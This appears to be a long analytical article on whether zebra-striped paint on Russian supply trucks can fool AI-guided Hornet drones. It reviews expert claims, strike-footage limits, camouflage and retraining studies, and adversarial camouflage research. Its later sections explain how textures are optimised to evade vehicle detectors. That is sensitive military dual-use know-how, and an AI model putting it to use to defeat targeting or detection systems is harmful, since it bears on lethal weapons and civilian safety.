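Sources disagree about whether a human or the Hornet drone chooses the target. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told the France 24 Observers that the Hornet can select a target by itself and recognise a Russian truck even without a connection to the pilot, but that the precise role of AI remained unclear. United24 Media made a stronger claim in its headline, *Ukraine’s Hornet Drone Is Now Hunting Russian Trucks on Its Own*, and RFE/RL mentions experts who think the drone may be able to identify and strike targets fully autonomously. Brave1's spokesman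 told RFE/RL that strikes are "always authorized by a human" and that AI may help with parts of the process. Perennial Autonomy would not comment to France 24. In April a source close to the company told Janes (2026) that the company does not support fully autonomous target selection, but the source was talking about the Bumblebee, another of its drones.

Most of these statements are compatible if Barros is describing what the drone can do and Brave1 what crews allow it to do. The Azov officer also distinguished the drone's abilities from his unit's policy. The journalist Serhii Okunev spent several days with a Hornet crew on the Pokrovsk front. He describes the operator giving a "confirm" command and placing a cursor over the vehicle, after which the drone locks on and follows it even if the driver swerves (Okunev (2026), in *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk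 front*). His account covers only one crew, working with a reporter present. A defence source told Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, that most Hornet strikes used AI guidance and targeting, but that phrase could describe either a drone that selects its own target or one that draws boxes around possible targets for a person to choose from.

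How well the paint works depends a good deal on whether the operator can select any vehicle in the picture or only objects that the software has already marked. None of these accounts makes this clear. If the operator can select any vehicle, a striped truck escapes only when both the software and the operator overlook it. Otherwise, fooling the software is enough.

### What the experts expect

De Cubber, the Belgian specialist, told RFE/RL that if the patterns are missing from the drone's database, "they would certainly have an effect on the performance of the detector". He does not say how large the effect would be. It could be too small to save any trucks, such as a fall in the detector's score from 0.95 to 0.85.

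Humphreys thinks the paint may work until engineers retrain the network, but he notes that a person easily sees through the disguise. In July, his group at the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab wrote that remote human operators still flew the battlefield drones, and that such tactics would probably spread as AI took over more of the work. On this view, the trucks' paint is meant to fool AI-guided drones, which are only beginning to come into use.

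The Brave1 spokesman said that Russian forces were "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine was continuously adapting, but declined to discuss specifics. We can infer that the developers had noticed the paint, but not whether it had caused them any trouble, because a developer might give the same answer either way.

Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, agrees with Humphreys about why the paint might work, and thinks it is useful even if it soon stops working. She told the France 24 Observers that it is quick and cheap, and that making the other side spend time adapting has some value in a war of attrition. Russia could benefit if engineers need weeks to counter a few tins of white paint.

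Defense Express was more doubtful. The dazzle paint of the First World War misled submarine officers who were estimating a ship's speed, heading and distance to aim torpedoes. According to Khomenko, the outlet pointed out that recognition software doesn't rely on those measurements. This is a fair objection to the historical comparison, but it doesn't address the argument that unfamiliar paint could confuse the software.

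Newdick also points out that the trucks are far more conspicuous to people than green ones, so the paint is useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to see them, even through a camera. That is hard to ensure on the supply roads. The Azov officer says his unit fits Starlink satellite terminals to its drones, which would let an operator watch the road from far away. However, RFE/RL notes that one operator may be able to oversee several Hornets at once, which makes it easier to overlook a truck.

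The second difficulty is that engineers could train a drone to look for the stripes. Nothing else on the battlefield looks like them, so the software could treat any striped vehicle as hostile, and the paint would make vehicles easier to identify. Marijan cautions that a system trained too heavily on one pattern may also react to a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. Civilians use the roads where the Hornets search for targets, so these false alarms could kill people. Newdick also acknowledges that it is unclear how hard it would be to keep up with an endless supply of new designs.

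### What the soldiers and bloggers report

Some of the sharpest doubts came from the Russian side. Charter 97 quotes the channel Military Informant, which thought broken silhouettes were unlikely to affect current algorithms but said only practice would show. Another channel, Two Majors, joked that the paint could help only if the KamAZ truck were driving in a herd of zebras. The blogger Kirill Fedorov pointed out that the paint is useless against a manually flown drone.

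Two Majors also reported showing a picture of the striped truck to three chatbots, Perplexity, Gemini and Grok, which all identified it as a truck and noticed the camouflage. The channel concluded that the Hornet's simpler software would recognise the truck too. That doesn't follow, because the chatbots run very large networks in data centres, and the truck was presumably the main subject of the picture. Few people had thought that the stripes make a truck inherently unrecognisable, and the test suggests that they don't.

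Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said on 3 June that the paint would not prevent strikes in any way and promised to hit "zebras, ostriches, rhinos", according to United24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He gave no numbers, and he was speaking four days after Defense Express reported the first striped truck, so he can't have had much experience of them.

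In mid-July, an operator with the call sign Malina told Okunev that the Russians were painting their vehicles like zebras in the belief that it confused the drone's AI. "We welcome their painting efforts", Malina said, adding that the Russians should keep at it and that it was better not to say more. The remark suggests that the stripes make trucks easier to find, as Newdick had predicted, but a crew that was losing targets to the paint would also have reason to say this, in the hope that the Russians would give it up as useless or suspect a trick. The remark is better evidence that the Russians were still painting trucks in July than that the paint was failing. Okunev reports that the crew's strikes had increased greatly, but doesn't say how many of the vehicles were striped.

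### Tyres, ships and painted decoys

Russia had tried to mislead image-recognition systems before. From about August 2023, satellite pictures showed car tyres laid out on its bombers. On one Tu-95MS at the Engels-2 air base, they covered the wings and the top of the central fuselage. Newdick's outlet, TWZ, suggested at the time that the tyres were there to confuse missiles and drones that use image matching, which compares the camera's view with a stored picture of the target.

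In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, used the tyres as an example in a discussion of AI models and their data. With tyres on top of the wings, Moore said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Newdick treats this as confirmation of what the tyres were for, but the quoted words describe only how models respond to such a picture, not Russian intentions or any missile that missed its bomber. Still, Moore was in a position to know about tests, and the remark is some evidence that an improvised covering, chosen without access to a network, can make recognition worse.

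Tyres probably work better on parked bombers than they would on trucks. A parked aircraft seen from above always has much the same outline, so an image-matching system may have only a few stored views to compare it with, and tyres spoil the match over a large part of the surface. A truck detector has to recognise many kinds of truck from many angles, so it should be harder to disrupt. The tyres also only have to stay in place while the bomber is parked, whereas anything added to a truck has to survive driving, which may be part of why the truck crews chose paint.

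According to Newdick, Moore also warned that programmers could spend an inordinate amount of time on computer vision and gain very little once a new pattern appeared. This is the best long-term argument for painting vehicles, but it assumes that each new pattern sets the software back, which experiments would have to test.

Newdick devotes only one sentence to ships, saying that Russian warships based in Crimea received special shading in the same period to break up their silhouettes, also as a defense against image-matching weapons. He doesn't name the ships or report any results.

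According to RFE/RL, Russia has painted the outlines of submarines and aircraft on the ground at its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete. Unlike stripes, which are supposed to keep a detector from recognizing a truck, these decoys are supposed to make it detect a target that isn't there. A decoy therefore has to reproduce cues that the network has learned, such as the outline of a wing, and it could fail if the system also checks for shadows or heat. If a decoy did fool a detector, that would suggest that the detector relied heavily on outlines, but it would be little evidence of whether stripes can hide a truck whose outline is still visible.

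### What strike footage leaves out

Measuring the effect of the paint would require knowing how many painted and unpainted trucks came within view of a drone, and how many of each the software found. Photographs and strike videos don't provide these counts. The photographs show striped trucks that were still intact, the videos usually end with a hit, and neither include the trucks that a drone flew past.

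The published strikes are only part of the total. By one count, analysts had located around 150 strikes on fuel tankers, trucks and other vehicles since early May, and NDTV notes that many more had probably gone undocumented. The France 24 Observers studied 13 videos. Rozouvan's source said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to September, though against targets that Janes describes as inside Russia.

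The videos alone are weak evidence of whether the paint works. Suppose that 100 published videos each show a hit on one truck, and two of those trucks have stripes. Even if a hit on a striped truck is as likely to be published as any other, we can't judge the paint's effect without knowing what share of the trucks on the road have stripes.

| Share of trucks with stripes | Risk to a striped truck, compared with a plain one |
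|---|---|
| 1% | About twice as high |
| 2% | The same |
| 10% | About one fifth |

Nobody has published the share of trucks with stripes, so the two videos could mean that the paint attracts drones, does nothing or prevents most strikes.

The assumption about publication is doubtful too. A press officer may well prefer footage of a burning striped truck to footage of another green one, because it makes better propaganda. If hits on striped trucks were five times as likely to be published, the middle row of the table would change from "the same" to one fifth. Russian channels, by contrast, might prefer to show a striped truck that returned safely.

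Even complete loss figures could mislead. A unit that takes the trouble to paint its trucks may also drive them at night, fit jammers or avoid the most dangerous roads, and the lower losses from those precautions would look like an effect of the paint.

Failed attacks are just as hard to interpret. Shumlianskyi's article, published on 25 May, five days before the first report of stripes, includes a picture of the wreckage of a Hornet that unsuccessfully attacked a Russian truck. It also mentions misses in which the automatic guidance failed to allow for small obstacles. Hornets were evidently missing some trucks before anyone is known to have painted one, so a wreck beside a striped truck would not show that the paint had caused the miss.

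The videos also don't show whether a person or the software found the truck. In many of them a red square appears around the vehicle before the drone dives. The square may mean that the operator has approved the attack, rather than that the AI has recognised its target. In Bild's account of the operator's screen, mentioned earlier, a box turned red only after that approval. The square could also belong to a tracker that the operator started with a click. So when a video shows a drone hitting a striped truck, the software may have recognised the truck at once, or it may have missed it completely while a person noticed the stripes.

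Engineers could answer much of this from the drones' own recordings. If a unit kept the full video of its flights, they could run the detector on it again and compare the scores of striped and plain trucks on the same roads, at similar distances and in similar light. They could also count the trucks that the detector missed. The Ukrainian side may well have done this, but its crews and developers have good reason to keep the result from the people painting the trucks.

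## Tests of ordinary camouflage and what retraining recovers

No published experiment seems to have measured how striped paint affects a vehicle detector. The closest tests used branches, nets and fitted covers on military vehicles, and patterned suits on people. In one of them, the researchers retrained a detector without any photographs of camouflaged vehicles, which suggests how engineers could respond to new camouflage.

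### Branches, nets and fitted covers

Stein, Eker and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research institute that does defence work, trained a detector to distinguish 15 classes of military vehicle (*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, 2026). They trained it on 360 photographs of vehicles without camouflage, 24 per class, and tested it on 303 real photographs of camouflaged vehicles: 93 with foliage, 141 with netting and 69 with multi-spectral covers, which are fitted and usually hide a vehicle from both heat sensors and ordinary cameras. They found camouflaged examples of only seven classes, so for comparison they used 190 photographs of the same seven classes without camouflage.

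The detector's mAP was 86.6 on the plain vehicles and 56.8 on the camouflaged ones. It was 54.1 with foliage, 60.4 with netting and 75.4 with multi-spectral covers. Each figure is the average of three training runs, which typically differed by a few points.

The fall of about 30 points probably reflects wrong labels more than missed vehicles. Most of the photographs are close-ups taken from the ground, with the vehicle still clearly visible, and Stein and colleagues say that the main difficulty was naming it. Six of the seven classes have similar tracks, hulls, turrets and barrels. If the detector labels an American M109 howitzer as a German Panzerhaubitze 2000, that counts as an error, but it wouldn't matter to a crew looking for any armoured vehicle. This version of mAP also averages results over ten standards for how well the box fits, from an overlap of 0.5 to 0.95, so a slightly loose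 box lowers the score too.

None of the seven classes is a truck, and none of the vehicles has stripes. The photographs also differ greatly from a drone's view of a road. A truck 20 pixels long shows a detector much less detail than a tank that fills the picture, so the same covering could reduce recognition more in drone images. On the other hand, a detector that only has to tell trucks from cars has an easier task than one that has to tell two kinds of howitzer apart.

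### Hiding the outline or changing the surface

Stein and colleagues attribute the differences to how each covering changes the vehicle's shape. Branches and nets break up the silhouette and disrupt the edges that the detector relies on. A multi-spectral cover changes the surface texture but leaves the contours largely intact. If they are right, paint should reduce detection less than a net does because it can't change the outline at all, and its effect would be closer to a loss of about 11 points than to a loss of 30.

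However, the 11-point loss comes from an uneven comparison, because the multi-spectral photographs show only four classes, while the 86.6 for plain vehicles covers seven. The real loss would be about 17 points if the detector scored 92 on plain vehicles of those four classes, and about 5 points if it scored 80.

Zebra stripes are also an extreme surface change. White stripes on dark green add many strong edges, while multi-spectral covers add few because they usually come in muted colours. The detectors tested by Theodoridis and colleagues also performed much worse when surfaces were entirely new, even though the outlines stayed the same. But the covers in the TNO photographs also hide parts of the wheels and barrels, which paint leaves in view. The result for these covers could therefore understate or overstate the effect of stripes.

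Painted patterns alone don't seem to prevent detection. Many of the vehicles that Stein and colleagues count as uncamouflaged presumably had painted blotches, since armies commonly paint Leopard and T-90 tanks that way. If so, the detector was trained on vehicles with such paint and detected them well.

### Patterned suits and random patterns

The best evidence on the effect of a pattern without branches or nets concerns people. Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues (2025), in *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment*, pasted a picture of one man into photographs of Dutch dunes and an Amsterdam street. They placed him at many positions and made him smaller with distance. His suit was either a single colour or an irregular pattern, both derived from the colours of one of the two scenes. They then ran YOLOv4-tiny, a small and fast relative of YOLOv8, on the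 images. Its average confidence score for detecting a person was 0.85 with the plain suits and 0.55 with the patterned ones.

If paint lowered a truck's score by as much, the score would fall below many plausible thresholds. But most of the difference came from figures close to the camera. On the Amsterdam street, the man in the dune-coloured pattern even scored higher when he was farther away. The researchers suggest that the pattern ran over the whole body without following the arms and legs, so the network no longer recognised a large figure as a person. At a distance, the patterned and plain suits scored about the same. Adding shading, which brings out the form of the body, raised the scores, again mainly at close range.

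This fits the idea that patterns work by disturbing local shape. The result may not hold for trucks, because a suit covers nearly the whole body while paint leaves parts of a truck bare, and real trucks also have natural shading. If it does hold, paint would have the least effect when the truck is small in the frame, which is when the drone is searching for it.

People searched for the man in some of the same pictures, and overall their results agreed well with the network's scores. The two differed at close range because the network was more sensitive than people to strong contrasts that broke up the figure. This gives some support to the Russian painters' apparent hope that a pattern can affect software without hiding anything from a person.

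*SeamCam* (2026), which proposes a measure of how well animals are hidden, describes a similar effect. When markings break up an animal's outline, a detector's candidate boxes either miss the animal or drift onto parts of the background with the same pattern. The drift requires a background that resembles the markings, and a supply road has no pattern like zebra stripes.

Two experiments with cars come close to a direct test of ordinary camouflage. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* (2020) reports that random, unoptimised patterns lowered a detector's average score for a car by as much as 0.33 in a driving simulator. In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?* (2026), Di, Cai and colleagues wrapped a whole real car in a computed pattern but did not test an ordinary one for comparison.

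### Retraining with edited photographs

Stein and colleagues wanted to know how much of the loss they could recover without collecting photographs of camouflaged vehicles to train the detector. They used two freely downloadable image-editing models, Qwen Image Edit and Flux.2, to add foliage, netting or a multi-spectral cover to the 360 training photographs, following written descriptions. Each model produced 1,080 synthetic pictures, three per photograph, in which the vehicle and the scene were supposed to stay the same.

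They mixed these pictures with the originals in several proportions and retrained the detector, keeping the total amount of training about the same. The best mixture was one quarter synthetic, which meant repeating each original nine times. As a crude alternative, they laid evenly spaced black bars across the originals at a random angle, covering 20% to 40% of the picture. The table gives the mAP on real photographs for the mixtures that were one quarter synthetic.

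| Added to the training images | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral | No camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 | 86.6 |
| Black bars | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 | 87.5 |
| Flux pictures | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 | 87.3 |
| Qwen pictures | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 | 87.7 |
| Pictures from fine-tuned Qwen | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 | 86.1 |

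Camouflage had lowered the detector's score by 29.8 points, and retraining on the Qwen pictures recovered 13.1 of them, or about 44%. For foliage alone, it recovered about 62%. The retrained detector did no worse on plain vehicles, which matters because an army may face both painted and unpainted ones.

Training with black bars recovered about a fifth of the loss, although the bars look nothing like branches or nets. The detector probably learned to identify a vehicle from the parts that remained visible. Adding bars to the Qwen pictures gave no further gain, which suggests that the detector had already learned this from those pictures. The bars look a little like the stripes on the Russian trucks, but they run across the background as well as the vehicle. Training on them might help the detector recognize striped trucks, though the researchers had none to test.

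The 44% is probably somewhat too high. Stein and colleagues had no separate camouflaged photographs for choosing among the training mixtures, so the figure comes from the mixture that scored best on the test images. When half of the training images were synthetic, the Qwen pictures raised the score to only 61.5, slightly less than the 62.8 for black bars. When three quarters were synthetic, they raised it to 63.8. The team also tested only one detector design, and acknowledges that others may benefit less. Still, the gain of 13 points is much larger than the differences between repeated runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

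### When synthetic pictures do harm

Retraining did not help with multi-spectral covers, which both editing models drew poorly. Adding Qwen's pictures lowered the detector's score on real covers of this kind from 75.4 to 70.9, and adding Flux's lowered it to 66.5. The Qwen drop could be partly chance, since repeated runs with those pictures varied by several points. Stein and colleagues suggest that the models' training data included plenty of foliage and netting but few examples of this specialised military equipment.

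The researchers improved the multi-spectral pictures by fine-tuning Qwen, which means training it a little further on a small set of examples. This required pairs of pictures showing the same vehicle with and without its cover. No such pairs existed, so the researchers had Qwen remove the covers from 14 photographs of covered vehicles. With the fine-tuned model's pictures, the multi-spectral score rose to 76.5, and to 79.8 when half of the training images were synthetic. That larger share lowered the overall score to 64.9, so the detector did better on one kind of camouflage but somewhat worse on the others. This version did use real photographs of camouflaged vehicles, but only to train the image editor, not the detector.

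Stripes should be easier to generate than multi-spectral covers. Zebra stripes are common in photographs, so an image editor can probably reproduce them, and paint doesn't change the truck's shape. An engineer could also put stripes directly on a 3D computer model of a truck. The stripes would still have to look like rough brushwork under dust and sunlight, or a detector may learn to recognise features that exist only in the synthetic pictures.

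That danger is greatest when engineers use synthetic pictures alone. When Stein and colleagues trained a detector only on Flux pictures, it scored 28.4 even on plain vehicles, apparently because it had learned flaws left by the editing. A detector trained only on Qwen pictures scored 72.4. Removing the roughly 10% of pictures with obvious faults, such as a missing gun barrel, made no meaningful difference, so the harmful flaws may be ones people don't notice. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) cites studies in which classifiers trained on generated images did worse than those trained on real ones, and recommends great caution in mixing generated images into military training data.

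### Training on random paint

Engineers who add each new camouflage to the training images are always reacting to the last design. The alternative, called domain randomisation, is to train the network on so many surfaces that it stops relying on paint. A program places a three-dimensional model of a truck in a scene and randomly changes its colours and textures for each picture, often along with the light, background and camera position. The truck might be purple with yellow spots in one picture and look like brick in the next.

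Work by Tobin and colleagues in 2017 made the idea well known. According to *CNN-Based Camera Pose Estimation and Localisation of Scan Images* (2025), they randomised the size, shape, position and colour of objects in crude computer-generated scenes. A robot arm trained on these pictures could then pick up objects in a real, cluttered room. They argued that a network trained on varied enough artificial scenes can cope with the real world without needing realistic pictures. The 2025 paper applies the same method, again with only synthetic training images, to calculate the camera's position from photographs of aircraft.

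Recent results on vehicles are encouraging, but they don't isolate the effect of random paint. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which a large set of simulated military vehicles improved a detector that had only a few real photographs to learn from. More varied simulated images improved it further. Variation in such work can include viewing angle and distance as well as paint, so it is hard to tell how much the paint contributed.

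Some kinds of variation seem to add little. *The Power of Light* (2026), a paper on lighting in synthetic images, mentions an earlier test in which random light colours did not improve performance much. For buildings seen from above, *Synthetic Data Matters* (2025) compared training with and without random textures at four sites, and concluded more broadly that synthetic data should match the target area well. This conflicts with pure randomisation, which deliberately includes pictures unlike anything in the real world. A reasonable compromise for the trucks might be to randomise the paint but keep the roads, vegetation and camera height realistic.

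Engineers can also train the detector to give consistent results. In a method that Hofmeijer and colleagues describe, training penalises the detector if its boxes or class scores differ between an original picture and an altered copy. If the copy differs only in the truck's paint, the detector should learn to give the same answer for both. Another method trains the network to represent whole pictures similarly across different conditions. This works less well for detectors, because the object fills only a small part of the picture and the background dominates the comparison. The problem would be worse with a distant truck.

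None of these studies trained a detector on randomly painted vehicles and then tested it on real ones with unfamiliar paint. Geirhos and colleagues' results with repainted photographs suggest that the method could work, but those photographs showed everyday objects rather than distant trucks in a landscape.

### How quickly the software could catch up

Humphreys told RFE/RL that retraining would take thousands of images. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University said Ukraine could update its algorithms after encountering enough painted trucks, according to Modern Ghana. If both mean photographs of real trucks, the paint could protect the first few hundred trucks, at least until the drones have filmed enough of them.

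The TNO result suggests that engineers don't have to wait that long. Humphreys may be right about the number of images, since Stein and colleagues used 1,080 synthetic ones, but they made them all from 360 photographs of plain vehicles. In another TNO study, *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an image generator on even fewer photographs, as few as eight for each of 15 vehicle classes, two of which were military trucks. The generator then produced 150 new pictures per class, and adding these to the training data raised the detector's mAP by up to 8 points. The only other real photographs were used for validation and testing. The study did not test new camouflage, but it shows that a handful of photographs can be enough to start from, and Russian bloggers published that many pictures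 of striped trucks within days.

Engineers would also have plenty of drone video in which nobody has labelled the vehicles. Luo, Lin and Lin (2025), in *Synthetic-to-Real Camouflaged Object Detection*, train a network on labelled synthetic pictures of camouflaged objects and then adapt it to unlabelled real pictures. This method could save much of the work of drawing boxes by hand.

Retraining needs only modest hardware. Stein and colleagues generated their images on one graphics card with 22.5 gigabytes of memory and fine-tuned Qwen on another with 45 gigabytes. They don't report how long this took in total. For a weapon, the slower steps may be checking that the new network doesn't misclassify civilian vehicles as targets, compressing it for the drone's computer and installing it on drones already with their units. No public source seems to report how long the whole process takes for the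 Hornet.

If, as a rough illustration, retraining and installation took two weeks and the painters introduced a new design every four weeks, each design would work for at most half of its time in use. The painters would also have to repaint every truck for each new design, because engineers can keep the old designs in the training set. A detector trained in advance on random paint might remove that two-week window, but a recovery like TNO's 44% would leave the painters part of their advantage even after the update.

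Some evidence also supports Newdick's point that engineers could train a drone to look for the stripes. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) tested computed patches on vehicles seen from above and trained a detector to look for the patches. Most of the patches were easier to detect than the vehicles. Larger and more opaque patches interfered more with the vehicle detector, but they were so easy to find that they gave the vehicle away. The study did not test stripes, but stripes over a whole truck are also large and opaque.

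## Patterns computed to defeat detectors, tested in simulation

The striped trucks probably don't carry an optimised pattern, but some experiments with optimised patterns also put a random or ordinary pattern on the same vehicle. Those comparisons are probably the closest to a controlled test of paint alone.

### How a program computes a pattern

The gradient described earlier shows how to change the pixels of one image, but paint has to work in many. The same door covers different pixels from each camera position and looks darker in shade, so researchers adjust the paint on a 3D computer model of the vehicle.

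The program starts with an arbitrary texture, a flat picture that wraps around the model. It draws the model at a chosen angle, distance and lighting, places it in front of a background, and runs the detector on the image. It then calculates how a small change at each point of the texture would affect the detector's score, and adjusts the texture slightly to lower that score. It repeats this for thousands of views. Most methods also penalize abrupt changes between neighbouring points, so the result is smooth enough to print or paint.

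Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, give the usual formula for this goal, which researchers call expectation over transformations. With the drawing step written out, it is:

min over T of E[ L( F( R(T, c) + B ), y ) ], with c ~ C

- T is the texture.
- c is one set of viewing conditions: the camera's direction, steepness and distance, and the light. C is the range of conditions from which the program picks c.
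- R(T, c) is the picture of the vehicle with that texture in those conditions, and B is the background.
- F is the detector, and y is the correct answer, such as "truck".
- L turns the detector's output into a single number, typically its confidence in the correct answer.
- E is the average over the conditions, and "min over T" means that the program looks for the texture with the lowest average.

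Suppose the detector's scores in four views are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, an average of 0.6. A change to the paint lowers the first two by 0.2 each but raises the last by 0.1. The average falls to 0.525, so the program keeps the change, although the vehicle is now easier to detect in the fourth view.

To find such changes, the program has to work out how the texture affects the picture and how the picture affects the score. Ordinary computer graphics make this hard, because a tiny shift can abruptly switch a point at the edge of a door between visible and hidden. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, a differentiable renderer, which makes these transitions gradual.

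### From CAMOU to trucks

CAMOU (2019), one of the first methods for vehicles, did not use a differentiable renderer. According to Lou and colleagues, its designers trained a second neural network to imitate the graphics and used that network to compute the pattern. Dual Attention Suppression (DAS, 2021) used a differentiable renderer but covered only part of the car, while the Full-coverage Camouflage Attack (FCA, 2022) covered the whole body. Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli (2024), in *TACO*, explain that the next method, DTA (2022), projected a repeating pattern onto the car, which distorted the pattern on curved surfaces. Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *ACTIVE*, reduced the distortion by projecting the pattern from three directions, which also let them use one pattern on cars of different shapes.

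Suryanto and colleagues also tested the older textures in CARLA, a driving simulator with more realistic light. The scores here and below are average precision for cars on a scale of 0 to 100, where a detected box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.5. In the simple renderer that its designers had used, the FCA texture lowered the score of the detector YOLOv3 to 52.1. The texture lost most of its effect in CARLA, where the score was 92.3, against 99.6 for a plain car. Reflections on the metallic bodywork, which the simple renderer had not reproduced, hid much of the pattern. The ACTIVE pattern scored 1.3 in its own renderer and 7.3 in CARLA.

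TACO is the closest of these methods to the case of the supply trucks, because it computes a pattern to hide a truck from YOLOv8. It lowers the scores for all 80 of the detector's classes, so that the detector doesn't just label the truck a "bus" instead. On new simulated images, YOLOv8's average precision for the painted truck was about 1%. The test covered only one truck model, whose exact shape the program had been given.

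### Ordinary patterns in the same tests

Suryanto and colleagues computed their pattern against YOLOv3 alone. They compared it with a random pattern and with what they call naive camouflage, a camouflage pattern not optimised by a program. The table shows the results for five simulated cars that they had not used to compute the pattern.

| Detector | Plain car | Random pattern | Naive camouflage | Optimised pattern |
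|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 86.0 | 66.9 | 60.7 | 22.6 |
| YOLOv7 | 92.5 | 85.7 | 69.6 | 41.6 |
| Dynamic R-CNN | 83.2 | 69.6 | 55.7 | 30.4 |
| Sparse R-CNN | 82.6 | 70.4 | 64.1 | 42.0 |
| Deformable DETR | 83.8 | 47.8 | 49.9 | 14.7 |
| PVT | 88.6 | 78.4 | 67.5 | 51.5 |

The two middle columns are the most relevant to the striped trucks. The random pattern lowered the detectors' scores by 7 to 36 points, and the naive camouflage lowered them by 18 to 34. The drop from naive camouflage was 40% to 57% of the drop from the optimised pattern. This supports the idea that paint chosen without knowledge of the network can substantially lower its score, and that the size of the drop depends heavily on the network. With the random pattern, YOLOv7's score barely changed, while Deformable DETR's fell by almost half.

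These figures may overstate how much stripes impair a military detector. The public networks tested were probably trained on few images of camouflaged vehicles, whereas a detector built to find army trucks should have been trained on many. But zebra-striped vehicles are rare in both kinds of training data, and the stripes have more contrast than most camouflage.

In a related test on YOLOv3, the early optimised patterns CAMOU and FCA did little or no better than naive camouflage. A plain car scored 90.7, the random pattern 70.0 and naive camouflage 60.3. CAMOU scored 59.2, and FCA scored 76.9, so FCA lowered the score less than the random pattern did. FCA also lowered the scores of four different detectors by nearly the same amount, 14 to 16 points, as ordinary paint should, although the program had computed it against only one of them. A competing team ran this test, but it suggests that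 a study without a random control can credit the computation with an effect that almost any bold pattern would have.

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) used an image generator to repaint vehicles in photographs. One version makes the vehicle look like its immediate surroundings, and the other makes it look like something common in that kind of scene, such as grass beside a motorway. The researchers trained the generator in two stages, first only to restyle the vehicle, and then also to lower a detector's score. The first-stage vehicles therefore provide a different kind of control, showing the effect of repainting before any optimisation against the detector.

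The tests used 400 everyday photographs from COCO and 728 aerial pictures of cars in New Zealand, taken from directly overhead at 12.5 centimetres per pixel. The detectors were Faster R-CNN, a widely used older design, and ViTDet, a newer one. Each figure for a repainted vehicle averages the two versions.

| Images and detector | Plain | Restyled only | Restyled and optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs, Faster R-CNN | 85.6 | 66.2 | 15.8 |
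| Everyday photographs, ViTDet | 91.4 | 72.9 | 15.9 |
| Aerial pictures, Faster R-CNN | 98.3 | 84.8 | 22.9 |
| Aerial pictures, ViTDet | 97.8 | 69.1 | 12.4 |

Restyling alone lowered scores by 14 to 29 points, about as much as the ordinary patterns did on simulated cars, but here that was only a fifth to a third of the total drop. This result is weaker evidence about the trucks, because the restyled vehicles blend into their surroundings, while zebra stripes stand out.

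The best-controlled comparison of random and optimised patterns concerns clothing. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes a program that builds a pattern from irregular cells, each in one colour from a fixed palette. The program can move the cells' centres but can't change the colours or the number of cells, so the random and optimised patterns differ only in their arrangement and look alike to a person.

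The researchers put these patterns on computer-generated people and tested YOLOv10 on them. On the stricter version of average precision, which also requires close-fitting boxes, the detector scored between 59 and 70 with the random patterns, depending on the palette, and between 26 and 29 with the optimised ones. Arrangement alone can therefore lower a detector's score by more than 30 points. The researchers did not report a score for plain clothes, so the experiment doesn't show how much the random patterns reduced detection.

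It also shows how easily that arrangement stops working. When the researchers kept the cells in place but changed the palette, the optimised patterns did about as badly as random ones. Changing a single colour mattered less, with a loss of up to 17 points. Fading and mud change all the colours on a truck, though probably by less than a new palette would. When the researchers computed patterns as rectangles to paste onto people in ordinary photographs, the optimised patterns scored only 2 to 6 points lower than the random ones.

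### Views from every side

A drone may see a truck from behind, from the side and from steeply above within a minute, so a pattern that works on average could still fail at a critical moment. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Reweighted Adversarial Camouflage for Physical Object Detection Evasion*, found that changes that help in one view often conflict with those that help in another. Their method, GRAC, calculates the best change for each view in a batch separately. It then adjusts each view's weight until the combined change lowers the detection scores across the whole batch, before altering the texture.

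Liang and colleagues tested the GRAC pattern on a simulated car at noon, at sunset, at night, in fog and in rain. On average, the detector found the plain car in 89.5% of cases and the car with the GRAC pattern in 6.0%. With a pattern from RAUCA, a 2024 method that also simulates weather, it found the car in 18.6% of cases. These figures are detection rates, not average precision.

Lou and colleagues, who include several of the GRAC researchers, extended this approach. They build the vehicle model from photographs, as a cloud of small translucent blobs, and store the paint's colour separately from the light falling on it. An earlier version mixed the two, so the program could give one spot on the car different colours when seen from different sides, which no real paint can do.

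They also noticed that three earlier methods failed in much the same views, whatever the pattern. They attribute this to the vehicle's shape and the parts that the pattern doesn't cover. Their program therefore keeps a running record of how hard each combination of angle, distance and light has been, and practises more on the hard ones. This amounts roughly to replacing the average with another quantity:

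τ · ln( e^(L₁/τ) + e^(L₂/τ) + … )

Here L₁, L₂ and so on are the scores in the separate views, and τ is a positive number. When τ is small, the largest score dominates the sum. Suppose one pattern scores 0.05 in three views and 0.85 in a fourth, and another scores 0.40 in all four. The first has the lower average, 0.25 against 0.40, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 will find the vehicle from one side. With τ = 0.1, the formula gives 0.85 for the first pattern and 0.54 for the second, so the program chooses the second. This step helped modestly, lowering the average over six detectors from 9.7 to 6.8.

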